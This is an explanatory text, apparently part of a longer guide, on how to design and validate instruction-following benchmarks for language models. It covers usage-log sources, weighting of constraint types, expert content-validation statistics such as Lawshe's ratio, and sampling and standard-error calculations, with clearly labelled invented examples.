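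Every exclusion narrows what the evaluation can claim to cover, so the builder should write each one down. Besides leaving out code and languages other than English, Lior and colleagues took only the first message of each conversation and removed toxic requests. Their filter also rejected requests that the assistant couldn't handle without first asking a question. They dropped the few requests with more than eight constraints and thinned out 15 constraints that each appeared in more than 40 requests. Thinning makes a collection more varied, but a builder who wants to match real use should keep constraints as common as they are in real requests.

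Builders also need a rule for separating a task from its constraints. For WildIFEval, Lior and colleagues had GPT-4o split requests into parts, using worked examples adopted from earlier research. One example is a request for a blog post that answers a list of questions about toasters, and the worked answer turns the questions into constraints, such as mentioning how long a toaster lasts. Another builder could reasonably count the questions as part of the task. Treating them as constraints produces more content constraints, which may partly explain why WildIFEval contains so many.

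### What people ask chat assistants

A builder without a private log has to rely on published evidence, and each source leaves out some users. For WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. In a sample of English opening messages, about 62% asked for creative writing or similar help, and about 7% concerned code. Only 53% of all turns were in English, and 41% of conversations had more than one turn.

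Zhao and colleagues warn that visitors to Hugging Face probably work in IT more often than the general population, and that links on Reddit brought in particular communities. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted anonymity. More than 10% of user turns triggered at least one of two toxicity filters. Users also had to agree to publication, so people with confidential work are presumably scarce.

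Small groups of users can also skew a public log. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct cluster of requests in WildChat for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the source of WildIFEval's requests. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models and came from Chatbot Arena and a public demonstration of the Vicuna model. Many visitors to such sites probably came to try out or compare models rather than to get help with a task they needed done, such as writing a letter.

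Newer logs aren't necessarily better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later traffic of the expanded WildChat collection and used only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that didn't come from real conversations. In WildChat's Australian conversations, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing often made up a third to a half of each month's total in 2023 and early 2024, while one category reached 60% in June 2025. Some of that shift could come from the same kind of activity rather than from a change in what people want.

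AI companies can draw on data from far more of their users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and over 70% of use was unrelated to work. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages and that programming made up only 4.2%. A test built on WildChat's proportions would therefore contain far more writing than one built on OpenAI's, although the two studies define their categories differently.

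The OpenAI study also shows why task should be one of the facets. According to National Review, about two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. IFEval's "write an essay" is a different task because it asks for new text. In WildIFEval, editing is the rarest of the eight constraint types.

But OpenAI's sample covers logged-in adults on consumer plans, leaving out business accounts and programs that call the model directly. OpenAI also hasn't released the conversations, so outsiders can't reclassify them by constraint type. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, note a similar limitation in Anthropic's usage reports on its assistant Claude. The reports give totals for categories that Anthropic chose, and they show use concentrated in high-income markets.

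Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. When an algorithm grouped the conversations without fixed categories, the largest group in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, and religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. By the end of the period, roughly a fifth of conversations in each country mainly expressed feelings or reflections. Nearly all the expressive conversations that one researcher read in full also contained a request that included what the user had disclosed. A builder who treats personal messages as chat without instructions would miss these requests.

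This sample has its own bias. The donors were all paid online workers, two-thirds were men, and many were students. People who use AI through WhatsApp or a search engine don't appear.

The usage studies therefore have better samples than WildIFEval, but they classify topics rather than constraints. WildIFEval classifies constraints, but it starts from a skewed sample and keeps only requests that clearly contain them. Neither source shows how often ordinary users set a word limit. A company can measure this by labelling the constraints in a random sample of requests from its own log. Even a perfect log would miss some of what users want, because people stop asking for things that models do badly. For example, users who have learned that an assistant can't count words may no longer set exact limits.

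### What developers ask agents

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, receive much longer instructions than chat assistants usually do. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects 707 instructions from 50 applications. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, compared with about 1.5 constraints in IFEval. Some constraints restrict how the agent may use its tools, and others apply only under a condition or appear only through an example. *AGENTIF* also identifies "meta constraints", which set priorities among other constraints, and this matters when those constraints conflict.

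Conditional constraints were especially hard. GPT-4o met only 35% of them, compared with 58% of the plainly stated ones. Newer models have improved on the benchmark as a whole, but they still score lower on it than on shorter tests. *SEIF* (Ren, He et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 met 66.1% of AgentIF's individual constraints, while its loose prompt-level score on IFEval was 89.1%. The gap would be even larger if both scores were measured the same way, because the IFEval score counts a prompt as correct only if every constraint in it is met.

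AgentIF pairs real system prompts with synthetic user requests. GPT-4o drafted about 20 requests for each application, and human annotators rewrote them to resemble real cases. Forty of the applications came from public GitHub collections, and ten came from an industrial system with around 200 daily users. Each application contributes about 14 instructions on average, regardless of how many people use it. AgentIF is good evidence that agent instructions are long and conditional, but its proportions don't show how often agents meet each type of constraint. A builder who wants to cover both agents and chat should write a separate task universe for each, because an average over the two would depend mostly on how many items each contributed.

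### Job analysis and the choice of weights

Licensing boards face a similar problem when they decide what an exam for nurses or electricians should cover. They usually solve it with a job analysis. A panel of practitioners lists the job's tasks, and then a large number of practitioners rate, in a survey, how often they do each task and how serious a mistake would be. The board combines the ratings into weights, which a committee reviews before they become the exam's blueprint. The organisation behind the US nursing exam repeats its survey about every three years because the work changes.

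A test builder can follow the same steps, with a few differences. The law defines the scope of nursing, but users of a chat assistant can ask for anything, so the builder has to decide what the test covers. The builder also needs to ask the people who give the instructions, rather than those who carry them out. A log is a better measure of task frequency than a survey because it doesn't depend on memory. But a log rarely shows what happened after a user copied a bad answer into an email, so the builder still needs to ask about the consequences of failure.

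Weighting by frequency of use suits a claim about how often users get what they asked for. The weights come from data, and others can check them. But a rare constraint gets few items even if breaking it does serious harm, as when a user with an allergy asks for a recipe without nuts.

Weighting requests by how bad a failure would be corrects this, and it suits a decision about whether a model is safe to release for a particular job. But these weights are harder to defend. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a missed allergy warning is ten or a thousand times worse than an overlong email, and the score can depend heavily on the answer. The weighted score is also no longer the share of requests that succeed, so the builder has to report it under another name.

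Equal coverage gives each type the same share of items. This helps a developer find weaknesses, because every type gets enough items for a separate pass rate. It also needs no usage data. But the weights depend on how the builder divides the types. If the builder splits length into exact counts and upper limits, length gets two shares instead of one, even though users' requests haven't changed.

### A worked example

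In the invented test, each prompt counts under its main constraint type. The company's log gives each type's share of use, and the model has a different pass rate on each type.

| Constraint type | Share of use | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 35% | 95% |
| Content | 30% | 80% |
| Length | 20% | 70% |
| Style | 15% | 60% |

The overall score is the sum of each weight times its pass rate. Weighted by use, it is 0.35 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 60, or 80.3%. With equal weights, it is the average of the four rates, 76.3%. A builder who tests only format and length, perhaps because programs can check them easily, covers 55% of the universe by weight and gets a score of (0.35 × 95 + 0.20 × 70) / 0.55, or 85.9%.

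Suppose the app feeds responses into a form that rejects long text, so breaking a length limit is four times as bad as any other failure. Weighting by severity then raises the weight of length from 0.20 to 0.80. The weights add up to 1.60, and the score is 76.4%.

The choice can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second invented model passes 80% of every type.

| Weighting | First model | Second model |
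|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | 80.3% | 80% |
| Equal coverage | 76.3% | 80% |
| Cost of failure | 76.4% | 80% |
| Format and length only | 85.9% | 80% |

The two models are practically tied when types are weighted by use. The first is clearly ahead if the test covers only format and length, and clearly behind if all types are weighted equally. The second model's score stays the same because weights affect a model's score only when its pass rates differ between types. Rankings may be more stable in practice. Lior and colleagues ranked 14 models separately on each constraint type and found that the rankings mostly agreed, though the one for persona and role agreed less with the others. Weights are therefore likely to matter more for estimating a model's absolute score, or for choosing between models with similar scores, than for telling weak models from strong ones.

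Leaving a type out is worse than giving it a debatable weight. The test of format and length covers 55% of the universe, and the first model succeeds on 85.9% of those requests, or 47.3% of all requests. The other 45% are untested, so without further assumptions the universe score could be anywhere from 47.3%, if the model fails them all, to 92.3%, if it passes them all.

### The blueprint

The blueprint turns the weights into a plan for item writers. It can't have a row for each of the 1,152 kinds of request, so the builder crosses the two or three facets most likely to affect the pass rate. The others need only roughly the right totals across the whole test. The invented company weights by use, and its log shows that 60% of requests come in opening messages and 40% later, so its blueprint might look like this:

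| Constraint type | Opening message | Later message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Content | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Length | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Style | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The smallest cell, style constraints in later messages, gets 5% of the test, or 25 of the 500 prompts, which is too few to estimate its pass rate precisely. The builder can write extra items for the cell and give each item in it less weight, so that the cell still counts for 5% of the score.

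The blueprint should include the date of the log, since use changes, and the company should publish the pass rate for each constraint type alongside the overall score so that other readers can apply their own weights. For example, if a firm that sends text messages has 50% length constraints, 20% format, 20% content and 10% style, the first model's expected score on the firm's requests is 76%, assuming the pass rates carry over.

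## Checking coverage with expert judgement

A blueprint specifies what a test should contain, but the finished items may not match it. Item writers tend to favour constraints that are easy to write, and a prompt meant to test style may test length instead. Educational testers check for such mismatches through content validation, in which domain experts compare the items with the description of the task universe.

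### Relevance and representativeness

An item is relevant if it belongs to the task universe, and panellists can judge this by reading items one at a time. To judge whether the set of items is representative, they also have to notice which parts of the task universe are missing from it.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. A 1982 review compared it with the nine diagnostic criteria for depression then in use. The questionnaire covered six well and two only partly, and it left out agitation. Rating each question for relevance would not have exposed that gap, because there was no question about agitation to rate.

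A benchmark for language models can also leave out whole kinds of task even when almost all its items are relevant. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions for a set of US school science standards. A former science teacher reviewed 240 of the questions and found that 236 (98.3%) matched their intended standard. But she also noticed that none included a diagram or graph, and none asked the reader to interpret data, although some of the standards require both.

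### Who sits on the panel and what they do

In *Validity evidence based on test content*, Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014) recommend at least ten panellists who know the subject thoroughly and have practised the rating task. For a nursing exam, the panellists would be nurses. For the invented 500-prompt test of a chat assistant, they should include adults who use the app for different kinds of writing and a few people who have read many of its logs, such as support staff. Item writers shouldn't take part, and neither should anyone whose work will be judged by the score.

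Panellists should begin by writing requests of their own, knowing only the claim that the score must support and who the users are, because reading 500 prompts first will tend to make them think of similar ones. Next, they learn the definitions in the blueprint, practise on a few sample items and discuss their answers. Each panellist then works through the real items alone. The builder analyses the results and brings the panel back together to discuss the items they disagreed on.

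Rating 500 prompts at a minute each takes one person more than eight hours. A builder can recruit 20 people and have each rate half the prompts, so that every prompt still gets ten ratings.

### Three ways to summarise the ratings

Charles Lawshe, an industrial psychologist, introduced the content validity ratio in 1975, when US civil rights law was forcing employers to show that their hiring tests had something to do with the job. Each panellist calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If N is the number of panellists and n the number who choose "essential", then:

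content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone chooses "essential", 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If 8 of 10 panellists call the note to tenants essential, its ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.6.

Nurse researchers more often use the content validity index. Panellists usually rate each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the item-level index is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. The scale-level index describes the whole test, but *The content validity index* (2006) found that researchers were calculating it in two ways, often without saying which. One is the share of items that every panellist rates as relevant, and the other is the average of the item-level indices. Suppose all ten panellists approve 300 of the 500 prompts and nine of them approve each of the other 200. The scale-level index is then 0.60 by the first method and 0.96 by the second. Lawshe used the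 name "content validity index" for a different quantity, the average ratio of the items that a panel keeps.

Aiken's V, which Lewis Aiken proposed in 1980, takes account of every point on the rating scale:

V = (average rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

If eight panellists give an item 3 out of 4 and two give it 2, the average is 2.8 and V is 0.6. If eight give it 4 and two give it 1, the average is 3.4 and V is 0.8. The item-level index is 0.8 in both cases. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe V as essentially the share of panellists who rate an item above the midpoint, but that description fits the item-level index better. V also has a weakness. The second item has the higher V even though two panellists consider it entirely irrelevant, so a builder should look at the individual ratings as well as the summary.

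### Whether eight votes out of ten are enough

For each panel size, Lawshe published the lowest ratio at which agreement exceeds chance, where chance means that each panellist tosses a coin to decide whether an item is essential. Lawshe's colleague Lowell Schipper calculated the values, but neither man explained how, and both died before other researchers began to question the table.

Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, concluded that Lawshe had mislabelled his table of critical values and that it was stricter than he had intended. For ten panellists, Lawshe's table sets the minimum ratio at 0.62, while their replacement sets it at 0.52. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, found that the values differed because Wilson and colleagues had approximated the number of votes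 with a smooth curve and had not corrected for votes being whole numbers. With the correction, Ayre and Scally reproduced Lawshe's values almost exactly for panels of ten or more. They advise against using the 2012 table.

They also calculated the exact probabilities, which are easy to check for a panel of ten. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 56 of them give eight or more heads, a probability of 5.5%. Only 11 give nine or more, a probability of 1.1%. Eight votes just miss the usual 5% limit, so the panel needs nine, a ratio of 0.8. Lawshe's 0.62 leads to the same decision, because a panel of ten cannot produce a ratio between 0.6 and 0.8.

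Other traditions use simpler cut-offs. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) recommends an item-level index of at least 0.78. The educational researcher James Popham suggested that seven in ten panellists should agree that an item fits its intended standard. Under these rules, panellists judge relevance or fit, which is a lower bar than "essential", but the number of votes required can still be compared.

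| Rule | Votes needed from ten panellists | Verdict on eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lawshe's 1975 table (0.62) | 9 | Reject |
| Ayre and Scally, exact value (0.80) | 9 | Reject |
| Wilson and colleagues, one-tailed (0.52) | 8 | Keep |
| Item-level index of 0.78 | 8 | Keep |
| Popham's seven in ten | 7 | Keep |

When the verdict is this close, a builder learns more by asking the two dissenters for their reasons than by choosing a rule. They may have spotted a real flaw, or they may think that one more prompt with a word limit adds little. Asking whether a prompt is "essential" is also part of the problem, since another of the same kind could replace almost any prompt in a 500-prompt test. It is better to ask whether each constraint type is essential and whether each item is relevant.

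Small panels are especially prone to agreeing by chance. If five panellists vote by coin toss, 19% of the items will get at least four approvals. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* corrects for chance by converting the item-level index into a modified kappa, which subtracts the probability of getting exactly that number of votes by chance. For four votes out of five, this lowers the value only from 0.80 to 0.76, so it gives the builder little warning. A larger panel helps more. By Ayre and Scally's calculation, panels of five, six or seven must be unanimous, while panels of ten or 11 need nine votes.

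None of these calculations allows for leniency. Panellists don't vote at random, and most of them probably expect the items to be reasonable. If each panellist calls 80% of items essential regardless of content, 38% of items will get nine or more votes out of ten. The builder can measure leniency by mixing in some prompts that clearly fall outside the universe, such as requests for computer code. If the panel approves many of those, its approval of the other items is weak evidence that they are essential.

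### Sorting items and writing requests

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond warn that panellists who know what an item is supposed to measure may rate it too favourably, partly to please the researchers. A sorting task makes this bias less likely. The panellists see the unlabelled items in random order, along with definitions of the blueprint's cells, and put each item in the cell where they think it belongs. The builder then compares their choices with the intended cells.

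Panellists can also rate how similar pairs of items are without seeing the blueprint. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling then turns the ratings into a map on which similar items lie close together. If the blueprint describes the items well, those from the same cell should form a cluster. But 500 items make 124,750 pairs, so a builder would have to use a sample of the items or ask panellists to sort the items into groups of their own choosing.

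Sorting shows whether the items are where the builder thinks they are, and the requests that panellists wrote at the start show what the items leave out. Two people who don't know who wrote each request look for a test item that matches it. They need a matching rule beforehand, such as "the same constraint type, applied to the same part of the response, in a similar task". The rule shouldn't be so loose that every request matches or so strict that none does.

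In the invented test, ten panellists sort the 500 prompts into cells, and a prompt counts towards a cell if at least seven of them put it there. Each panellist has also written 20 requests, 200 in total.

| Blueprint cell | Items planned | Items the panel put there | Requests the panel wrote | Requests with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, opening message | 100 | 118 | 38 | 35 |
| Content, opening message | 100 | 82 | 46 | 36 |
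| Length, opening message | 50 | 56 | 22 | 21 |
| Style, opening message | 50 | 34 | 24 | 15 |
| Format, later message | 75 | 84 | 14 | 12 |
| Content, later message | 50 | 38 | 26 | 12 |
| Length, later message | 50 | 54 | 16 | 14 |
| Style, later message | 25 | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| No agreed cell | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 200 | 150 |

The panel put fewer items under style and content than the builder had planned, and more under format and length. For example, the builder had labelled "keep it short and punchy" as style, but most panellists put it under length. If the builder takes an unweighted average over the 478 items with an agreed cell, the first invented model from the weighting example scores 82.1%, compared with 80.3% under the intended weights. The score is higher because the test has too many format items, which this model handles best.

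Overall measures of fit can hide such gaps. Two come from the education researchers Andrew Porter and Norman Webb. Porter's index is the proportion of overlap between two tables, which is 88% here. Webb's widely used criteria set a minimum of six items for each broad topic, and every cell in the table has at least that many. Yet the cell for style constraints in later messages has fewer than half the items it needs.

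The builder can correct the proportions by writing more items of the existing kinds or by changing the weight of each cell, but neither is enough for the largest gap in the last two columns, where 14 of the 26 requests for content constraints in later messages have no match. The builder reads these 14 and finds that nine ask the assistant to change one part of a text and leave the rest alone, as in "shorten the second paragraph but don't touch the dates". The test has no items like this, and extra weight on the cell would only make the existing items count for more. The builder therefore has to write some items of the missing kind or state that the score doesn't cover them.

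The panellists' requests are useful for finding gaps but not for setting weights. The ten panellists are not a random sample of the app's users, so the 75% match rate doesn't mean that the test covers 75% of what users ask. People asked to invent requests may also think of unusual ones more readily than the routine ones they type every day.

### Language models as content raters

Panels are slow and expensive, and researchers have begun to try language models as raters. Schroeder and colleagues had three models check whether each science question was accurate and fitted its standard. They dropped the 89 questions on which the models disagreed and any that all three rejected. The teacher approved 98.3% of a sample of the remaining questions, which suggests that the models let few irrelevant questions through. Her review doesn't show how many good questions were dropped, because she saw none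 of them. She was also the only reviewer and a co-author of the study, although she had no part in generating the questions.

All four questions she rejected were on the right topic but missed what the standard requires students to do with it. One was about the unit of frequency, while the standard concerns how a wave's amplitude relates to its energy. A rater that relies on similar vocabulary could easily make the same mistake with constraints. It might match "write about dates" with "don't change the dates" because both mention dates, even though they test different things.

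*Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) compared language models with a human panel. Ten graduate psychology students used Lawshe's ratio to judge how well items from two personality questionnaires fitted five traits. The researchers also used language models to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and predicted the item's trait from that embedding. The students did better on a questionnaire that describes behaviour, while the models did better on one that uses short descriptions such as "talkative". Models trained on the relationships between words did better than general-purpose ones.

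If that pattern carries over to constraints, "use no commas" should be easier for models to classify than "make it sound like something I'd say to my sister". But the study's model, MPNet, dates from 2020 and only produces embeddings, so the study is weak evidence of how well 2026 chat models would do if they read the blueprint and explained their choices.

Models are well suited to the tedious work of matching requests to items. Comparing 200 requests with 500 items involves 100,000 pairs, but a model can propose the closest few items for each request so that people only have to check those. Using models to judge coverage is riskier. The three models in the science study saw one question at a time, so they could not have detected that the whole set lacked diagrams. Even a model that sees the whole set may miss the same gaps as the model that wrote it.

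### Whether content evidence is evidence of validity

Some theorists deny that even a panel's careful judgement is evidence of validity. In 1975 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity concerns what scores mean, so evidence for it has to come from studies of scores, and a panel studies only the test. Fitzpatrick accepted this argument in *The Meaning of Content Validity* (1983). She examined six definitions of content validity, concluded that each described something else, and recommended dropping the term. She preferred "content representativeness" for what a panel establishes about how a test samples its domain. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick called the traditional division into content, criterion and construct validity "fragmented and incomplete" and proposed a single concept covering both what scores mean and how people use them.

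Robert Guion, an industrial psychologist, took a middle position in 1977. He would accept a measure because of its content, but only under five conditions. The behaviour must have a generally accepted meaning, and the domain must be unambiguously defined and relevant to the purpose of the measurement. Qualified judges must agree that the test samples the domain adequately, and the measure must be reliable. Judges can't establish reliability by reading the items, so even Guion's conditions require some study of scores.

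Messick's argument is stronger for language models than it was for school exams because of training to the test. Such training makes a model's score a weaker guide to how well it follows constraints that aren't in the test. The items themselves don't change, so a panel would rate them the same as before.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond concede the logic of the objection but keep the term "content validity" because practitioners and the public understand it. They follow Sireci's 1998 account, which gives content validity four elements: a clear definition of the domain, relevant items, adequate representation of the domain and a sound process for developing the test. They see the dispute as mainly about names. Fitzpatrick's position partly supports this view, since she accepts that a representative set of items gives some reason to expect similar performance across the domain, although she wants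 studies of scores to confirm it.

They also quote the psychologist Robert Ebel, who argued in 1956 that a tester can't avoid judging content by studying scores instead. Suppose the builder of the chat test skips the panel and shows that higher-scoring models get more approving ratings from users. Somebody must still decide whether those ratings reflect how well the assistant followed instructions or only how pleasant it was, which again means judging whether a measure covers what it should.

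## Drawing the sample and choosing its size

Once the blueprint is done, the builder has to pick the items and decide how many to include. How the builder picks them determines which requests the score applies to. The score's precision depends on the number of items and on how many share a constraint type.

### How benchmarks choose items now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a keyword search left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept 445. The reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, with only moderate agreement (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

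| Sampling method | How the builder chooses items | Used at least partly | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defines a task space and picks items from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keeps the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Defines a task space and draws items at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience | Takes a dataset that is easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

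The total for convenience sampling is uncertain because the paper gives 27.0% once as the total and once as an addition to the 12.3%.

Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling and argue that a small, well-drawn test can be more valid than a large one. Their example of a poor sample is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics contest. Because the contest bans calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

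Sampling at random from an unrepresentative list doesn't produce a representative sample. IFEval, for example, draws its constraints at random from 25 hand-picked types.

### Random, stratified and clustered samples

In a simple random sample, such as 500 requests drawn at random from an invented company's log, every request has the same chance of selection. If a model passes a share p of n requests, the binomial formula gives a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which is 1.8 percentage points if the model passes 80% of the 500. The sample's mix of requests will only roughly match the log's. If style requests make up 15% of the log, they could easily make up 13% or 17% of the sample.

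A stratified sample keeps the proportions of the groups fixed. The builder divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of prompts at random from each. With the blueprint weights of the invented test, the sample has 175 format prompts, 150 content, 100 length and 75 style. Differences between the groups no longer add to the error. For the first model in the weighting example, this lowers the standard error from 1.78 to 1.69 points, about as much as adding 56 prompts would. The gain is small because most of the variation is between prompts in the same group.

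The builder can also draw 125 prompts from each group and then weight the groups by the blueprint, which lowers the standard error of the style pass rate from 5.7 to 4.4 points. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used equal numbers to check its judges on both weak and strong models, and warns that the resulting agreement figures don't describe the judges' average agreement on the benchmark's raw output.

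A third option, Neyman allocation, gives more items to strata that are large or have variable results. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese language models, first runs 5% of each stratum to measure the variability, then uses it to assign the rest. In the invented test, this would move about 70 prompts out of the format stratum, where the model nearly always passes, and lower the standard error to 1.62 points. But the best allocation differs between models, so Neyman allocation suits a private estimate better than a fixed public test.

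In a clustered sample, the builder draws some groups, takes several items from each and leaves the other groups out. A company might draw 100 users and take five requests from each. One person's requests tend to be alike, so a fifth request from the same user adds less information than a request from someone new. Constraint types usually work as clusters too. A builder might write 20 prompts with "at most N words" and no prompts for most of the other constraint types users could ask for.

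### Reweighting a skewed sample

If a sample has the wrong mix, the builder can sometimes correct the score afterwards by reweighting the items. The expert panel for the invented test put 202 prompts under format, 120 under content, 110 under length and 46 under style. Style therefore has 9.6% of the items instead of 15%, so each style item should count 1.56 times, while each format item should count 0.83 times. Reweighting brings the first model's score from 82.1% back to 80.3%. It also makes the score somewhat less precise, because a few style items now count heavily. The standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 for a stratified sample of the same size in the right proportions.

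The groups can also be levels of difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote existing prompts in different writing styles and dropped rewrites that had changed the meaning. How often a rewrite kept the meaning varied with the question's difficulty, so the surviving prompts could contain too many easy ones. The researchers sorted the original prompts into ten levels of difficulty, using the average score of several models, and weighted the surviving prompts to restore the original mix of difficulty.

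Reweighting assumes that a group's sampled items resemble the ones missing from the sample. The choice of mix can also change the ranking of real models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scored 15 open models on four samples from one large collection of questions. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the smaller Qwen3-30B by 73.4% to 72.6% on a random sample, but lost by 72.7% to 74.4% on a sample matched to the requests in Chatbot Arena.

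### Deduplication and filtering

Builders often clean a sample, and each cleaning step changes which requests the sample represents. Removing near-duplicates gives frequent requests less weight, as does the thinning of common constraints in WildIFEval.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on about 100,000 monthly requests from a company's internal applications. Many requests came from templates with only a few words changed, so a random sample was full of near-duplicates. Choosing prompts to be as different as possible avoided the near-duplicates but distorted the mix of applications. The distance between the sample's mix and the real one, where 0 means identical, rose from 0.001 to 0.683.

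Tsymboi and colleagues' own method groups requests by template and gives each template items in proportion to the square root of its request count. A template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many items as one with 100, instead of 100 times as many. This produced the most varied sample, with a distance of 0.281. They say that the method does not sacrifice representativeness, but 0.281 is much larger than 0.001. A builder who keeps the original counts can use them as weights to recover the real proportions.

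Filters can also remove whole kinds of request. *SEQUOR* takes its constraints from real conversations, removes near-duplicates and keeps only constraints that work with many different tasks. This filter keeps "All responses must be snarky" but would probably remove "give the date when the water comes back on", which fits few other requests.

*ComplexIF* kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but also possible ones that the model couldn't do. The remaining pool had between 1 and 113 tasks per constraint type, and about 65% of the tasks had a single constraint. *ComplexIF* then capped each type at 50 tasks and favoured tasks with more constraints, which lowered the single-constraint share to 46%. The resulting sample is more even, but its proportions come from the cap rather than from what users ask for.

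Filtering for difficulty lowers scores. Suppose a builder discards every prompt that three current models all pass, which removes 60% of the requests. A new model that would pass all the discarded prompts and half of the others scores 50% on the test, although it satisfies 80% of the original requests. The builder should record how much the filter removed. Keeping only the prompts that one particular model failed is also unfair to that model, because some of its failures were bad luck that other models may not share.

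### Why constraint types matter more than prompts

Suppose the invented test has K constraint types with m prompts each. Across all the types the builder might have included, the model's pass rates have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20. For instance, it might pass 95% of keyword prompts but only 55% of prompts that require an exact word count.

The result on a single prompt is a pass or a fail, with a total variance of 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16. Differences between types account for 0.20², or 0.04, of this. The remaining 0.12 comes from differences between prompts of the same type and from chance. The score averages the first part over K types and the second over Km prompts:

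variance of the score = 0.04/K + 0.12/(Km)

With 25 types and 20 prompts each, the variance is 0.0016 + 0.00024 = 0.00184, and its square root gives a standard error of 4.3 points. The table shows the results of the same formula for other ways of dividing 500 prompts.

| Constraint types | Prompts per type | Standard error | Binomial formula | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 4.3 points | 1.8 points | 5.75 |
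| 100 | 5 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.00 |
| 250 | 2 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 1.25 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.00 |

The binomial formula gives 1.8 points in every row because it uses only the pass rate and the number of prompts. It is correct only if each prompt has its own randomly drawn type. For a claim about the 25 tested types alone, the first term disappears and the standard error is 1.5 points, so the binomial figure is slightly too large. For a claim about constraints in general, the binomial figure is less than half the correct standard error.

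Even with 5,000 prompts of the same 25 types, the standard error is 4.0 points, so a smaller test with more types can be more precise. Wei and colleagues list 541 prompts of 25 types for IFEval and 300 prompts of 58 types for IFBench. If the invented pass rates applied to both tests and each prompt had one type, the standard error would be 4.3 points for IFEval and 3.3 for IFBench. These figures treat the types as a random sample, although neither test's types were drawn at random.

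Choosing types separately within the four blueprint groups helps more than stratifying independent prompts does. In the invented test, differences between the groups account for about 0.016 of the 0.04 variance between types. If the 25 types are spread over the groups in proportion to their weights, only the remaining 0.024 contributes to the standard error, which falls from 4.3 to 3.5 points.

A new type costs more than a new prompt because someone has to think of it and write a checker or a criterion for a judge. The best number of prompts per type is √((cost of a type / cost of a prompt) × (0.12/0.04)). If a type costs as much as 12 prompts, that is √36, or six. At that ratio, the original design of 25 types and 500 prompts costs as much as 800 prompts. For slightly less, the builder could have 44 types with six prompts each, or 264 prompts in total, and a standard error of 3.7 points.

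### The design effect

The last column of the table is the design effect, the variance of a score under the actual design divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 gave a formula for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

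Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the invented test it is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25, so 20 prompts per type give 1 + 19 × 0.25, or 5.75. Dividing 500 by 5.75 gives 87, so the test is as precise as 87 independent prompts.

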